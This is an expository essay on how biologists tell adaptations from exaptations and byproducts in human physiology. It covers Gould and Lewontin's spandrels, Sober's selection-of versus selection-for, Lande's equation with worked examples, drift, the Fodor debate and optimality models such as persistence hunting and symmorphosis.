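# Adaptations and byproducts in human physiology, and what a trait reveals about the process that produced it

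## What adaptation, exaptation and byproduct mean

A trait is any measurable property of an organism, such as the concentration of haemoglobin in its blood or the length of its jaw. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection built or spread because of the effect it now has. An exaptation is a trait that is useful now but that selection did not build for its present use, though it may have built it for a different one. A byproduct, or spandrel, is a trait that arose because of its ties to other traits, without raising fitness itself. For example, bone is white because it is full of calcium, and no one thinks the whiteness ever helped anyone survive.

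The distinction between adaptation, exaptation and byproduct matters because two traits can be equally useful today but have different origins. A physiologist who learns what a useful feature of the body does still has to find out how it arose. Artificial intelligence researchers face a related problem when they infer what a neural network's training favoured from the trained network's behaviour.

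### Selection, heritability, fitness and drift

*Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) illustrates the three ingredients of natural selection with finches that live on nuts. The birds vary in beak shape. Chicks tend to inherit their parents' beak shape. Birds with beaks better suited to cracking nuts survive more often and so leave more chicks, and over many generations the better shape becomes common. Selection can only change the frequency of variants that already exist, and it does so without foresight.

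Heritability measures how much of the difference between individuals is passed to the next generation. Geneticists write it as h² = V_A / V_P, where V_P is the total variance of the trait in a population and V_A is the part of that variance due to the separate, additive effects of genes. For a single trait, the expected change in the average after one generation of selection is R = h²S, where S is the difference between the average of the parents and the average of the whole population. If the people who had children averaged 10 grams per litre more haemoglobin than the whole population, and the heritability were 0.3, their children would average about 3 grams per litre above the old average. Because heritability concerns differences, it can be close to zero for a trait that genes plainly build, such as the number of human fingers, where most variation comes from accidents.

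Fitness is an individual's expected reproductive success relative to others in the population. Survival contributes to fitness only to the extent that it leads to reproduction. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton widened the idea to inclusive fitness, which adds an individual's effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by how closely they are related (one half for full siblings).

Chance also changes populations. Each generation draws its genes from a finite number of parents, so some variants become more common and others rarer by luck, just as ten coin tosses often fail to give five heads. Biologists call this genetic drift. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) gives the standard figures for its strength. A new mutation with a selective advantage of s has about a 2s chance of becoming established, so a mutation that raises fitness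 by 1 percent disappears about 98 times in 100. Where the population size multiplied by the strength of selection is around 1 or less, drift commonly spreads a harmful variant to the whole population.

### Two questions about a trait

Most of these terms depend on whether selection built the trait for the role under discussion and whether the trait helps its bearer now.

| | It helps now | It does not help now |
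|---|---|---|
| **Selection built it for this role** | Adaptation: sweat glands, which cool the body | Vestige: the small muscles around the ear, which in many other mammals turn the ear towards a sound |
| **Selection did not build it for this role** | Exaptation: the open joints of a baby's skull, which ease its passage through the birth canal | Byproduct without a use: the whiteness of bone |

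Darwin used the skull joints as an example in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), and Gould and Vrba revived it in *Exaptation* (1982). The plates of a baby's skull meet at flexible seams, called sutures, which let the head change shape during birth. Sutures may be indispensable to human birth, but they are far older than it. Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles also have them, even though they only have to get out of a broken egg. He concluded that sutures arose from "the laws of growth" and that mammals later took advantage of them. Someone who knew only mammals could easily assume that sutures exist because they help with birth.

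Darwin's comparison shows that birth did not produce the sutures, but not whether selection later adjusted them in humans, for example by delaying their closure because late closure made birth safer. Gould and Vrba call such a change a secondary adaptation. The delay would then be an adaptation for birth, while the sutures themselves would still be an exaptation for it.

Vestiges are harder to identify than textbooks suggest. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths, 1999) describes the human appendix as an adaptation that once housed cellulose-digesting bacteria but no longer does anything for us. Biologists have since proposed that it supports the immune system or shelters useful gut bacteria. If they are right, the appendix belongs in the left-hand column.

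A byproduct can also acquire a use. "Byproduct" describes how a trait arose and "exaptation" describes its relation to a present role, so one trait may be both. Reading is a likely example. It is highly useful, but Sterelny and Griffiths think it is probably a side effect of older, more general mental abilities, which have not changed in the few thousand years since writing spread.

### Where the distinctions came from

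George Williams, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), called adaptation "a special and onerous concept that should not be used unnecessarily". Lewens (2008) quotes this line in *Adaptation* and illustrates the idea with a screwdriver, which is good at levering the lids off paint tins although nobody designed it for that. Williams wanted biologists to keep the word "function" for what selection had designed a trait to do, and to call its other results "effects". Calling a trait an adaptation is therefore a claim about its past, and it needs evidence beyond the trait's usefulness.

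Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin thought that most of their colleagues agreed with this in principle and ignored it in practice. Their paper opens with St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on four round arches and leaves a tapering triangular space at each corner. The mosaic in each space has an evangelist in the wide upper part and a river in the narrow part below. It fits so well that a visitor might think the space was made for the picture. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists make this mistake with organisms when they divide the body into traits, propose a benefit for each, and attribute any remaining imperfection to a trade-off between benefits.

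Gould and Lewontin's best example is a study of bluebirds by the biologist David Barash. He placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates the first time, but were much less aggressive the later times. Barash interpreted this as an evolved defence against being cuckolded, which would be pointless once the eggs were laid. Gould and Lewontin replied that the males might have recognised the dummy the second time. Barash had not tested this by showing the dummy to a male for the first time after laying. Another group repeated the work on a related species and found no aggression towards mates at any stage, then offered a new adaptive story to explain both results.

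Gould and Lewontin still regarded selection as the most important mechanism of evolution. They objected to the habit of drawing conclusions that no result could disprove.

Three years later Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word "exaptation" for a useful trait that selection had not shaped for its current use. Some biologists, notably Walter Bock, used "adaptation" for anything that helps an organism now. Others followed Williams and reserved it for traits that selection had shaped for their current use, which left other useful traits without a name. Gould and Vrba also proposed "aptation" for all useful traits, whatever their origin, but that term never caught on.

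Their account of bone shows how one trait can be both an adaptation and an exaptation. In a scenario they took from the palaeontologist L. B. Halstead, early vertebrates laid down calcium phosphate in the skin as a store of phosphate for their metabolism. Much later, bone replaced cartilage in the internal skeleton and came to carry the body's weight. The machinery for making bone would then be an adaptation for storage and an exaptation for support, while the extra mineral and the layout of the skeleton would be adaptations for support. Human bone still does both jobs and holds about 90 percent of the body's phosphorus.

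### Origin, maintenance and acclimatisation

A trait can persist for a different reason than the one that made it common. Suppose a trait becomes common by drift and then turns out to be useful, so selection removes people who lack it. Selection explains why the trait persists but not how it became common. Under the philosopher Elliott Sober's definition, which many philosophers accept, this trait is not an adaptation, because an adaptation for a task must have become prevalent because it helped with that task. In 1993 the biologists Kern Reeve and Paul Sherman proposed a definition that leaves out history. They define an adaptation as the variant with the highest fitness among a specified set in a given environment, so the drifted trait could qualify.

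Lewens compares the advantages of the two definitions. Reeve and Sherman's suits someone who wants to know why one variant prevails over its likely rivals, and it doesn't require them to reconstruct the distant past. Sober's historical definition distinguishes what a trait is for from what it happens to do. But if "adaptation" means a product of selection, then "selection explains adaptation" is true by definition, and Darwin seems to have discovered nothing. Lewens replies that Darwin discovered that selection explains particular things, such as eyes, wings and instincts, which is not true by definition. The historical definition is the right one for a report on a trait's origin, provided that nobody reads "not an adaptation" as "selection has no effect on it".

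Physiologists have often also used "adaptation" to mean a reversible adjustment of one individual's body to its conditions, with no change in anyone's genes. A clearer name for this is acclimatisation. For example, a person who moves from the coast to a high plateau makes more red blood cells over the following weeks and loses the extra cells after going home. Gould and Lewontin contrasted acclimatisation with the genetic resistance to malaria of people who carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene. They treated human adjustment to altitude only as acclimatisation, which was reasonable in 1979, but geneticists have since found that selection also changed genes in some highland populations. People also inherit the capacity to acclimatise, though not the extra red cells, and selection may have produced that capacity.

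### Two meanings of function

"The function of the heart is to pump blood" can mean that hearts exist because pumping blood helped ancestors survive and reproduce, or that pumping is what the heart contributes to the circulation, however hearts came about. William Harvey, who described the circulation in the seventeenth century, must have meant something like the second, since he believed God had made the heart.

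In *Biofunctions* (2002), Ruth Millikan calls the historical kind of function a "proper function" and compares it with the kind Robert Cummins described in 1975. A part has a proper function if its ancestors had some effect that helped keep the lineage going. The part keeps that function even when it cannot perform it, so a deaf ear still has the function of hearing. A Cummins function is a part's contribution to some capacity of a larger system, and the analyst chooses the capacity. Clouds have the Cummins function of producing rain in the water cycle, but they have no purpose and cannot malfunction. Millikan regards both notions as legitimate and thinks it pointless to argue over which is the true meaning of "function".

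The two kinds of function often coincide, as they do for the heart, but they can differ. Sterelny and Griffiths note that the colour of blood plays an essential part in blushing, although it was not selected for that effect. Anatomy and physiology mostly study functions of Cummins's kind. A study that shows what a part contributes to the body establishes a function in that sense, but a claim about selection needs separate evidence.

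### Disputes over "exaptation" and "spandrel"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked both terms in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), beginning with the architecture. The curved surfaces under the dome of St Mark's are, strictly, pendentives, and builders had other ways to fill the corners, including the squinch, which they had known since about the seventh century. Dennett argued that the Venetians chose pendentives because the church was meant to display mosaics, and a smooth surface shows them well. On his account, biology's most famous example of a spandrel is therefore an adaptation.

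Dennett is right about the surfaces, but a round dome on four arches does leave four gaps, and he concedes that something has to go there. He also accepts that byproducts exist, saying that even a perfectly designed factory would produce wastepaper. The remaining dispute is about how common and how important byproducts are, and church architecture cannot settle that question.

Dennett's objection to "exaptation" is more fundamental. He argues that every adaptation, traced back far enough, comes from a structure that had some other use or none. Every adaptation is therefore an exaptation, and the term distinguishes nothing. The human milk protein alpha-lactalbumin is a good test case. It helps to make milk sugar, and its gene descends from a copy of the gene for lysozyme, an enzyme that kills bacteria. By Dennett's reasoning, alpha-lactalbumin is an exaptation. Gould and Vrba had already classed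 it as an adaptation for making milk sugar, because evolution altered the copied gene for that job. They called lysozyme itself an adaptation against bacteria and an exaptation with respect to milk.

So the terms describe a trait in relation to a role, and ancestry alone does not determine which term applies. Lloyd and Gould (2017) state in *Exaptation Revisited* that a trait selection favoured for one task cannot be an exaptation for that task, though it can be one for another. Lewens adds that the distinction holds only if biologists can tell selection that shapes a trait for a role from selection that merely favours it once it has the role. Often they cannot, and this seems a more serious problem than Dennett's regress.

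In *The Evolution of Exaptation, and How Exaptation Survived Dennett's Criticism*, Pievani and Sanguettoli (2020) reply that the idea has proved useful in research. They cite a computational study by Aditya Barve and Andreas Wagner, who sampled random networks of known metabolic reactions, requiring only that each network could sustain life on one particular carbon source. The networks could typically sustain life on several other carbon sources too. This shows how easily unselected abilities arise in such systems, but the simulation doesn't show how many real metabolic abilities began that way.

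Sterelny and Griffiths raise a different objection. They read Gould and Vrba as giving a special status to the first selection pressure in a trait's history. On their own view, a trait is an adaptation for every purpose that helps to explain why it still exists, and flight explains why there are feathers today as much as warmth does. They would keep only the distinction between past selection and present usefulness. That distinction is enough to explain why a trait persists, but explaining what first produced the trait also requires knowing the order of events. Sterelny and Griffiths accept that the word "exaptation" is useful only for describing that order.

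In *Spandrels and trait delimitation*, the biologist Mark Olson (2019) criticizes the idea of "architectural constraint", that some traits follow inevitably from how an organism is put together. If such traits existed, calling them adaptations would be a serious error, because selection needs variation to work on. Olson credits Gould and Lewontin with prompting valuable research on the limits and biases of development. But after forty years, he finds virtually no examples of spandrels in the primary literature and concludes that architectural constraint does not exist.

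Candidates have appeared since. *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism* (2023) proposes one in the leaves of plants that take in carbon dioxide at night. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) describes a model in which the large human brain is a byproduct of direct selection on the number of mature ovarian follicles. Neither seems to be what Olson was asking for. The brain model recovers the brain sizes of six hominin species, so brain size can clearly vary in it, and it changes because selection acts on something else. That is a weaker idea than architectural necessity, but most biologists require no more than this to call a trait a byproduct. *Consciousness at sea* (2025) points out that anyone who proposes a byproduct still has to explain both the selected trait and its developmental link to the byproduct, so neither "byproduct" nor "adaptation" should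 be the default answer.

Olson thinks the metaphor is still useful for a problem that Gould and Lewontin raised but left aside for lack of space, which is what counts as one trait. Nearly all mammals, including giraffes and humans, have seven bones in the neck. The length of a giraffe's neck is plausibly an adaptation and the number of bones in it is not, though both are features of the same bones. In *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation*, DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023) show the extent of the problem with an experiment on flies, in which selection changed the shape of an arbitrary patch of wing less than 0.2 millimetres across while leaving the rest largely alone. If any such patch can be a trait, an organism has indefinitely many traits, and the old question of whether most traits are adaptations has no answer. The question has to be whether a particular trait is an adaptation, and whoever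 asks it has to say where that trait begins and ends.

### Evolutionary physiology

Evolutionary physiology is the study of how the workings of bodies evolved. It took shape under that name in the late 1980s and 1990s, when comparative physiologists began to combine their laboratory measurements with quantitative genetics and evolutionary trees. Evolutionary physiologists start from functions in Cummins's sense, such as how blood carries oxygen or how skin sheds heat, and ask what part selection played in producing them.

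Researchers use several kinds of evidence to work out how a trait evolved. Some compare the trait's performance with what an engineer would expect of a good design, or compare the trait across species whose relationships they know. Others measure whether people who differ in a trait also differ in survival or in number of children. Embryology can reveal that two traits grow from a shared process, genomes and ancient DNA can preserve signs of past selection, and breeding experiments on animals show directly what changes when selection acts on one trait alone. These methods suit different questions. Counts of surviving children show whether a trait helps now, while a trait's distribution across species is evidence about when it arose. Darwin used this second kind of evidence to tell that skull sutures were older than live birth.

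## Why the existence of a trait is weak evidence that selection favoured it

If every member of a species has a trait, natural selection may well have spread it. But selection can also spread a trait that never helped anyone, because the trait is tied to another that did. Chance can also spread a trait without any selection.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The philosopher Elliott Sober uses a toy to illustrate the problem. A closed tube contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. Discs divide the tube, with wide holes in the top disc and narrower holes in each disc below. When a child shakes the tube, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones drop to the bottom. The toy has sorted the balls by colour as well as by size, but only size affected where they landed, so a small ball painted red would still have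 fallen to the bottom.

*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) describes such cases by distinguishing selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection for a trait when having it causes them to be fitter. In the toy, there is selection of green balls but selection for small ones.

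Suppose some animals in a population have hearts and others do not. The hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Some generations later every animal has a heart, because pumping blood helped animals survive and reproduce. The noise is now universal too, and while the population still varied, the noisy animals had more offspring than the silent ones. Neither fact shows that the noise ever helped. There was selection for pumping but only selection of the noise, which spread because it came with pumping. An adaptation requires selection for the trait, so the noise is not an adaptation.

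### Lande's equation

For a single trait, R = h²S is the same as R = V_A × (S / V_P). The quantity S / V_P is the selection gradient, written β, which measures how much relative fitness changes with each unit of the trait. In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande extended this form of the equation to any number of traits:

response = G × β

Here β is a list of each trait's selection gradient, which is the trait's effect on relative fitness with the other measured traits held constant. G is a matrix of the additive genetic variance of each trait and the genetic covariance of each pair of traits. A positive covariance means that genes which increase one trait tend to increase the other.

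Suppose the traits are leg length and arm length, each with a genetic variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 0.6. The equation then becomes:

- change in legs = (1 × β for legs) + (0.6 × β for arms)
- change in arms = (0.6 × β for legs) + (1 × β for arms)

| β for legs | β for arms | Change in legs | Change in arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.38 | +0.1 |
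| 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.32 | 0 |

When arm length has no effect on fitness, arms still lengthen by 0.3 in a generation because selection favours longer legs. If longer arms reduce fitness, with a gradient of −0.2, arms still lengthen by 0.1. The increase stops only when the gradient reaches −0.3. These gradients are steeper than most that biologists measure in nature, but halving them all would halve the changes.

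A biologist who measured only arms would also wrongly conclude that selection favoured long arms. If arm and leg lengths vary together in the same way as the genes for them, people with long arms would have more children, and the gradient calculated from arms alone would be 0.3. Adding leg length to the analysis would reduce it to its true value of zero. An unmeasured trait could also distort the figure for legs. A selection gradient is therefore evidence of selection for a trait only to the extent that the study included the other traits that matter.

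Biologists can also solve the equation backwards to estimate past selection from G and the change that took place, as anthropologists have done for the human chin. They have to assume that G stayed much the same throughout, which is less likely over longer periods.

### Pleiotropy, linkage and drift

Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, is one of the two main causes of genetic covariance. Selection for one of the gene's effects also spreads the others, including neutral or harmful ones. Sterelny and Griffiths give the example of the female spotted hyena, whose clitoris resembles a penis. Hyenas use it in greeting ceremonies, but Sterelny and Griffiths regard it as a side effect of selection for aggression and the hormones that drive it. Later experiments made this account less certain, because the daughters of hyenas given drugs that block male hormones during pregnancy still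 developed the organ.

The other cause is linkage. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to a child together, so selection for a variant of one gene also spreads whatever variant is next to it, which geneticists call hitchhiking. The association weakens over time because paired chromosomes exchange segments when the body makes eggs and sperm. If the chance of an exchange between two genes is 1 percent per generation, half the association disappears in about 69 generations, or roughly 2,000 years in humans. By then the neighbouring variant may already have reached everyone. Associations caused by pleiotropy don't weaken automatically in this way, although new mutations that affect only one of the traits can weaken them.

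Drift can spread a variant that is neither useful nor tied to a useful trait. If a variant has no effect on fitness, the probability that it will eventually replace all its rivals equals its current frequency. A population of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies of most genes, so a new neutral mutation has a 1 in 20,000 chance. But any of those copies can mutate, so neutral mutations arise 20,000 times as often in the population as in a single copy. These two effects cancel out, and neutral variants take over at the rate at which a single copy mutates, whatever the size of the population.

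Drift also changes traits that depend on many genes. If mutation keeps the genetic variance at V_A, the average of a trait typically drifts by about √(V_A × t / N) in t generations, where N is the effective number of breeding individuals. With V_A = 1 and N = 10,000, drifting by one unit takes 10,000 generations, roughly the age of our species. Selection on legs in the example above would produce the same change in two generations. Drift can therefore explain modest differences that built up slowly, but not large and rapid ones.

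### How much the existence of a trait proves

A trait can appear through a tie to another trait or through drift, which limits what its existence shows about selection. Suppose that 30 percent of traits of a certain kind were selected for, and that such a trait would appear with probability 0.9 if selected for and 0.6 otherwise. Of 1,000 possible traits, selection would have favoured 300, of which 270 would appear. Of the other 700, 420 would appear. Selection would therefore have favoured 270 of the 690 traits that appear, so seeing a trait raises the probability that it was selected for from 30 percent to only about 39 percent.

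The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if selection favoured the trait, divided by its probability if selection did not. Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the initial odds of 3 to 7 by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 7, which is again a probability of 39 percent. When the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence either way. For example, a pumping heart thumps whether or not the noise is useful, so the existence of the noise is not evidence that selection favoured it.

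The figure of 0.6 is invented, and it would be far too high for some traits. An eye has so many parts arranged to form an image that it would almost never appear as a side effect or by drift, so its existence is strong evidence of selection. The existence of a simpler trait, such as the shape of a bone or the level of a substance in the blood, is weaker evidence because other changes can easily alter such traits.

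Learning that a trait is useful is often only weak evidence that selection favoured it. If 80 percent of selected traits and 40 percent of other traits are useful today, the likelihood ratio is 2, and learning that a trait is useful raises the probability of selection from 39 percent to 56 percent. An observation with a probability of 80 percent under selection and 10 percent otherwise would raise it from 39 percent to 84 percent.

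Several kinds of observation can have ratios that high:

- The trait has many parts that all suit one demanding task.
- Distantly related species evolved the same trait independently in similar conditions.
- Changing the trait alone, in an experiment, lowers fitness.
- A gene variant behind the trait spread faster than drift could plausibly have carried it.

We can multiply the likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent. Usefulness and good design, for instance, overlap heavily, so counting both in full would exaggerate the case for selection. A benefit proposed after looking at the trait is bound to fit it, so a correct prediction about something nobody had yet examined is much better evidence.

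### Can selection distinguish traits that always occur together?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini think that the problem lies in the theory of natural selection itself. Fodor gave an early version of this argument in his 2007 London Review of Books essay *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*. He asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. The two traits occur in the same bears, and he knew of no version of the theory that could be used to determine which one was selected for.

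Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, who both accept evolution and common descent, make the full argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They argue that to say selection favoured the heart's pumping, and not its thumping, is partly to claim that pumping would have spread even without thumping, whereas thumping alone would not have. In the actual population, however, the two always occurred together, so they had exactly the same correlation with fitness.

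Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that selection can favour a particular trait only if a mind does the selecting or there are laws of nature about which traits raise fitness. Breeding involves a mind. Domestic animals often have curly tails, floppy ears and patchy coats as well as the traits that breeders wanted, and we can ask the breeders which traits those were. But natural selection has no mind, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think that no such laws exist, because a trait that helps one creature in one place harms another elsewhere. They conclude that the theory of natural selection cannot explain why organisms have the traits they do.

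Lande's equation shows that a trait can change even when selection favours only a different, correlated trait. If the covariance between legs and arms were 1 instead of 0.6, both would lengthen by 0.5 whether selection favoured only long legs or only long arms. We could not then tell from the changes in average length which trait selection had favoured.

The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher replied in a 2010 review, *Misunderstanding Darwin*, that causation distinguishes a trait that is selected for from the traits correlated with it. If dark moths leave more offspring because they are dark, then there is selection for dark colour, and no further mechanism is needed to make the distinction. They also accused Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini of denying that there is any fact about which of two correlated traits causes reproductive success. In a response written for the paperback, Fodor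 and Piattelli-Palmarini called that view preposterous and said they had never held it. They agreed that scientists can separate correlated causes by experiment, but said that natural selection cannot.

Sober thinks this concession defeats their argument. Selection for a trait is a matter of what causes reproductive success, so if there are facts about such causes, there are facts about selection for traits. Biologists can discover these facts by stopping a heart's pumping but not its noise, or the reverse. If two genes always occur together, they can disable each one in turn and then both. Experimenters need minds to find out which trait matters, but the trait would matter without them, just as the holes in the toy sort balls by size without anyone's help. Fodor's bears can be tested in the same way. A white bear on dark ground is still white but no longer matches its surroundings, so its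 hunting success there would help to show which property matters.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that if "selected for" means "causes reproductive success", then the fact that a trait causes reproductive success cannot explain why it was selected for. Lewens's answer to the similar worry about "adaptation" also applies here. Biologists want to explain why hearts became common, and the effect of pumping on survival and reproduction does explain that.

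The disagreement about laws is harder to settle. Sober's main example is a model of the sex ratio that the geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Suppose a randomly mating population has 80 males and 20 females, who produce 200 offspring. Every child has one mother and one father, so females average 10 offspring and males 2.5. Parents who produce daughters will therefore have more grandchildren, as long as sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. The advantage disappears when the sexes are equally common. This generalisation covers any population that meets its conditions, including populations that have never existed.

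*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) compares the theory of selection with classical physics. Physicists have separate laws for the sources of gravitational and electrical forces, and a common law for how any force moves a body. Biologists likewise have separate models of what creates selection for sex ratios or for altruism, and common equations for the effects of selection. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that the law of gravity involves only masses and distances, whereas general laws of fitness would need a term for every kind of creature and environment.

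They may be right that no single formula predicts which traits will be favoured everywhere. But they accept that biologists can trace how whiteness helped particular polar bears escape notice, and they call such accounts natural history. Such an account is enough to claim that a particular trait was selected for. People can still dispute whether a collection of models and histories counts as a theory, but the answer does not affect how biologists should investigate a jaw or a blood protein.

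### Whether selection maximises fitness

Selection makes fitter variants more common, but it can make the whole population less fit. In a simple model, asexual animals meet in random pairs, and each has one offspring by default. An altruist gives its partner 0.5 extra offspring and has 0.2 fewer itself, while a selfish animal does neither. A population of altruists averages 1.3 offspring each. But a selfish animal always has 0.2 more offspring than an altruist with the same partner, so selfishness spreads until everyone is selfish and the average has fallen to 1.

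The result changes if altruists tend to meet each other. Sober gives the condition for altruism to spread as r > c/b, where c is what the altruist loses, b is what the recipient gains, and r measures how much more likely an altruist is than a selfish animal to have an altruistic partner. Here c/b is 0.4, and r is about 0.5 for full siblings, so altruism between siblings would spread.

Under Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", as Grafen (2018) restates it in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, the part of the change in average fitness that is due to selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. A variance cannot be negative, so this part of the change cannot be negative either, but the total change can be.

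Suppose the share of altruists in the randomly paired population falls from 50 to 40 percent. Replacing altruists with fitter selfish animals raises average fitness by 0.02, if the help each animal receives stays the same. But having fewer altruists to give help lowers average fitness by 0.05, so the total change is −0.03. Grafen attributes only the gain of 0.02 to selection, because the loss depends on conditions that arise after selection has acted. Many mathematical geneticists accept the theorem but doubt its importance, because they want to know the total change. Both sides agree on the arithmetic, and neither view implies that populations become steadily better at reproducing.

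Selection may not give everyone the fittest combination of genes, even when the fitness of each combination is fixed. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose that people without the variant are 90 percent as fit as those with one copy, and that people with two copies have no children. Selection then keeps the variant at about 9 percent of all copies of the gene. This frequency gives the highest average fitness possible under random mating, but only about one person in six has the fittest combination. If everyone had that combination, the population would not stay that way, because about a quarter of the children would inherit two copies.

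We also cannot always tell which measure of fitness selection favours. Suppose one type of organism leaves two offspring every year, while another leaves one in bad years and three in good years. Both average two, but after one bad year and one good year, each organism of the steady type has four descendants and each of the variable type has three. Lewens argues in *The natures of selection* that selection against variable numbers of offspring undermines Sober's attempt to separate selection cleanly from drift. If he is right, no sharp line separates traits that spread because they helped from traits that spread by luck, though most cases will still clearly be one or the other.

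Selection depends only on differences in reproduction that have already occurred. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith stresses in *It Got Eaten*, in the London Review of Books, that new variants do not arise because they will be useful. Selection also cannot favour a currently harmful variant because of benefits it will bring in a thousand generations, which Sterelny and Griffiths compare to being refused credit. A harmful variant can still spread by drift or because it is tied to a useful trait, and can later turn out to be a step towards something valuable, but its future value plays no part in its spread.

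For the same reason, the absence of a useful trait is weak evidence that selection opposed it. Fodor points out that nobody explains the lack of winged pigs by supposing that they once existed and died out. Winged pigs probably never arose, so selection had none to remove. A flying pig would need wings, a lighter body, different muscles and a different metabolism. Selection could assemble these over many generations only if the intermediate stages were favoured or spread in some other way.

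## Evidence from how well a trait does its job

In 1802 the clergyman William Paley argued that the parts of an eye, like those of a watch, suit their purpose too well to be an accident, and concluded that God had designed them. Darwin agreed that the fit needed explaining, but attributed it to natural selection. Lewens quotes a modern version from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who calls an organ well designed if it has features that a knowledgeable engineer might have built in for some sensible purpose, such as seeing. This reasoning, still known as the argument from design, holds that a trait is unlikely to be an accident if it is complex, uses a lot of resources and is precisely suited to a task.

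Suppose a sharp image requires five properties, such as the curve of the cornea and the position of the lens, and each works over only a tenth of its possible range. If the five varied independently and for reasons unrelated to sight, all of them would be right about once in 100,000 cases. Selection is far more likely to produce this result, because it can improve one property at a time and keep each improvement. The parts of a real eye grow together, so they do not vary independently, but no known side effect of growth would line them up to form an image.

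Sweating uses up water and salt, which strengthens the case that it is an adaptation. If it brought no benefit, people who sweated less should have left more children. But selection can also spread a wasteful trait that is tied to a useful one, as with the longer arms in the earlier example.

When a trait does its job well, that is evidence of adaptation only for the properties that help it do the job. Blood is red because haem, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin that binds oxygen, absorbs blue and green light. Everyone has red blood, and haemoglobin is very well suited to carrying oxygen, but its colour does not help it do so. Carbon monoxide takes oxygen's place on haemoglobin and turns blood bright cherry red while depriving the body of oxygen. Octopuses carry oxygen perfectly well in blue blood, using a copper-based protein. Redness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for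 carrying oxygen. It is a byproduct of haem's chemistry, even if it now plays a part in blushing.

### Optimality models

Biologists can use an optimality model to judge more exactly whether a trait is well designed. The modeller lists the options open to the organism, chooses a measure of success, states the constraints, then works out which option does best and takes it as the prediction.

Morin and Winterhalder (2024), in *Ethnography and ethnohistory support the efficiency of hunting through endurance running*, built such a model of a hunter chasing a gemsbok, a large African antelope. The options are walking and running. The measure of success is the net energy gained per hour of pursuit:

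R = (E − ct) / t

Here E is the energy in the edible meat, t is the time spent in pursuit, and c is the energy the hunter uses per hour. The animal yields about 160,000 kilocalories. The hunter uses 58.5 kilocalories per kilometre when walking and 69 when running. Three hunts in four succeed, so each kill takes, on average, a third more time than a single hunt.

| Pursuit | Hours per kill | Net kilocalories per hour |
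|---|---|---|
| Walking 8 km at 4 km/h | 2.67 | 59,930 |
| Running 4 km at 10 km/h | 0.53 | 300,128 |
| Running 16 km at 10 km/h | 2.13 | 74,515 |

Running brings in more energy per hour than walking, even if the hunter has to run twice the distance to exhaust the animal. The hunter uses very little energy compared with what the meat provides, so time matters much more. Even if runners catch their prey only 40 percent of the time and walkers 80 percent, running is still better when a walking pursuit takes more than twice as long as a running one.

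A model like this can go wrong at each stage. The list of options may be badly chosen. Lewens shows how much this choice matters by asking what we would be like without eyes. One possible answer is that we would die of infections in our empty eye sockets, but then eyes would absurdly count as adaptations for keeping germs out. The gemsbok model compares running only with walking, and an ambush might work better than either.

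The measure of success may also be wrong. Hora, Pontzer and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing walking and running in persistence hunting*, simulated 56,133 hunts in which the prey escaped unless it overheated before the hunter gave out. Successful hunts by walking used 10 to 30 percent less energy than those by running but took twice as long. Which gait looks better therefore depends on whether success is measured by energy spent or by food per hour. Both measures are only stand-ins for reproduction, which is what selection acts on.

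A model can also mislead because its constraints are wrong. Carrier (1984), in *The Energetic Paradox of Human Running and Hominid Evolution*, relied on measurements indicating that a person uses the same energy to run a kilometre at any ordinary speed, whereas a horse has one economical speed for trotting and another for galloping. He proposed that a hunter could exhaust a horse fastest by running at 16 or 17 kilometres an hour, midway between the two. Later laboratory studies found that most people also have an economical running speed, although it is less pronounced than in other mammals. This undermines Carrier's tactic but not the gemsbok model, in which the hunter's energy use hardly matters.

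Even a correct prediction may not be evidence of selection. Hunters can learn from experience that running is worthwhile, whether or not selection shaped their legs for it. A modeller who keeps changing the options or constraints until the prediction matches the observations has tested nothing, as Gould and Lewontin complained.

### Symmorphosis

The best-known attempt to test for optimal design in physiology concerns oxygen. Oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood, which the heart pumps through capillaries to the muscles, where mitochondria use it to release energy. In 1981 Richard Taylor and Ewald Weibel proposed that each step has only as much capacity as the whole pathway needs, and called this symmorphosis. A heart that could deliver twice as much oxygen as the mitochondria could use would waste tissue. Weibel, Taylor and Hoppeler (1991), in *The concept of symmorphosis*, pointed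 out that most evidence for economical design was anecdotal, and that a hypothesis as strict as theirs could be refuted.

To test it, the group exercised animals on treadmills to measure their maximum rate of oxygen use, and measured the structures along the pathway. They compared mammals of very different sizes, and athletic and less athletic animals of similar size, such as dogs and goats. Weight for weight, a dog can use more than twice as much oxygen as a goat, and the volume of mitochondria in its muscles is greater by about the same factor. Its capillary volume is greater by a smaller factor, but dog blood contains more red cells, which makes up most of the difference.

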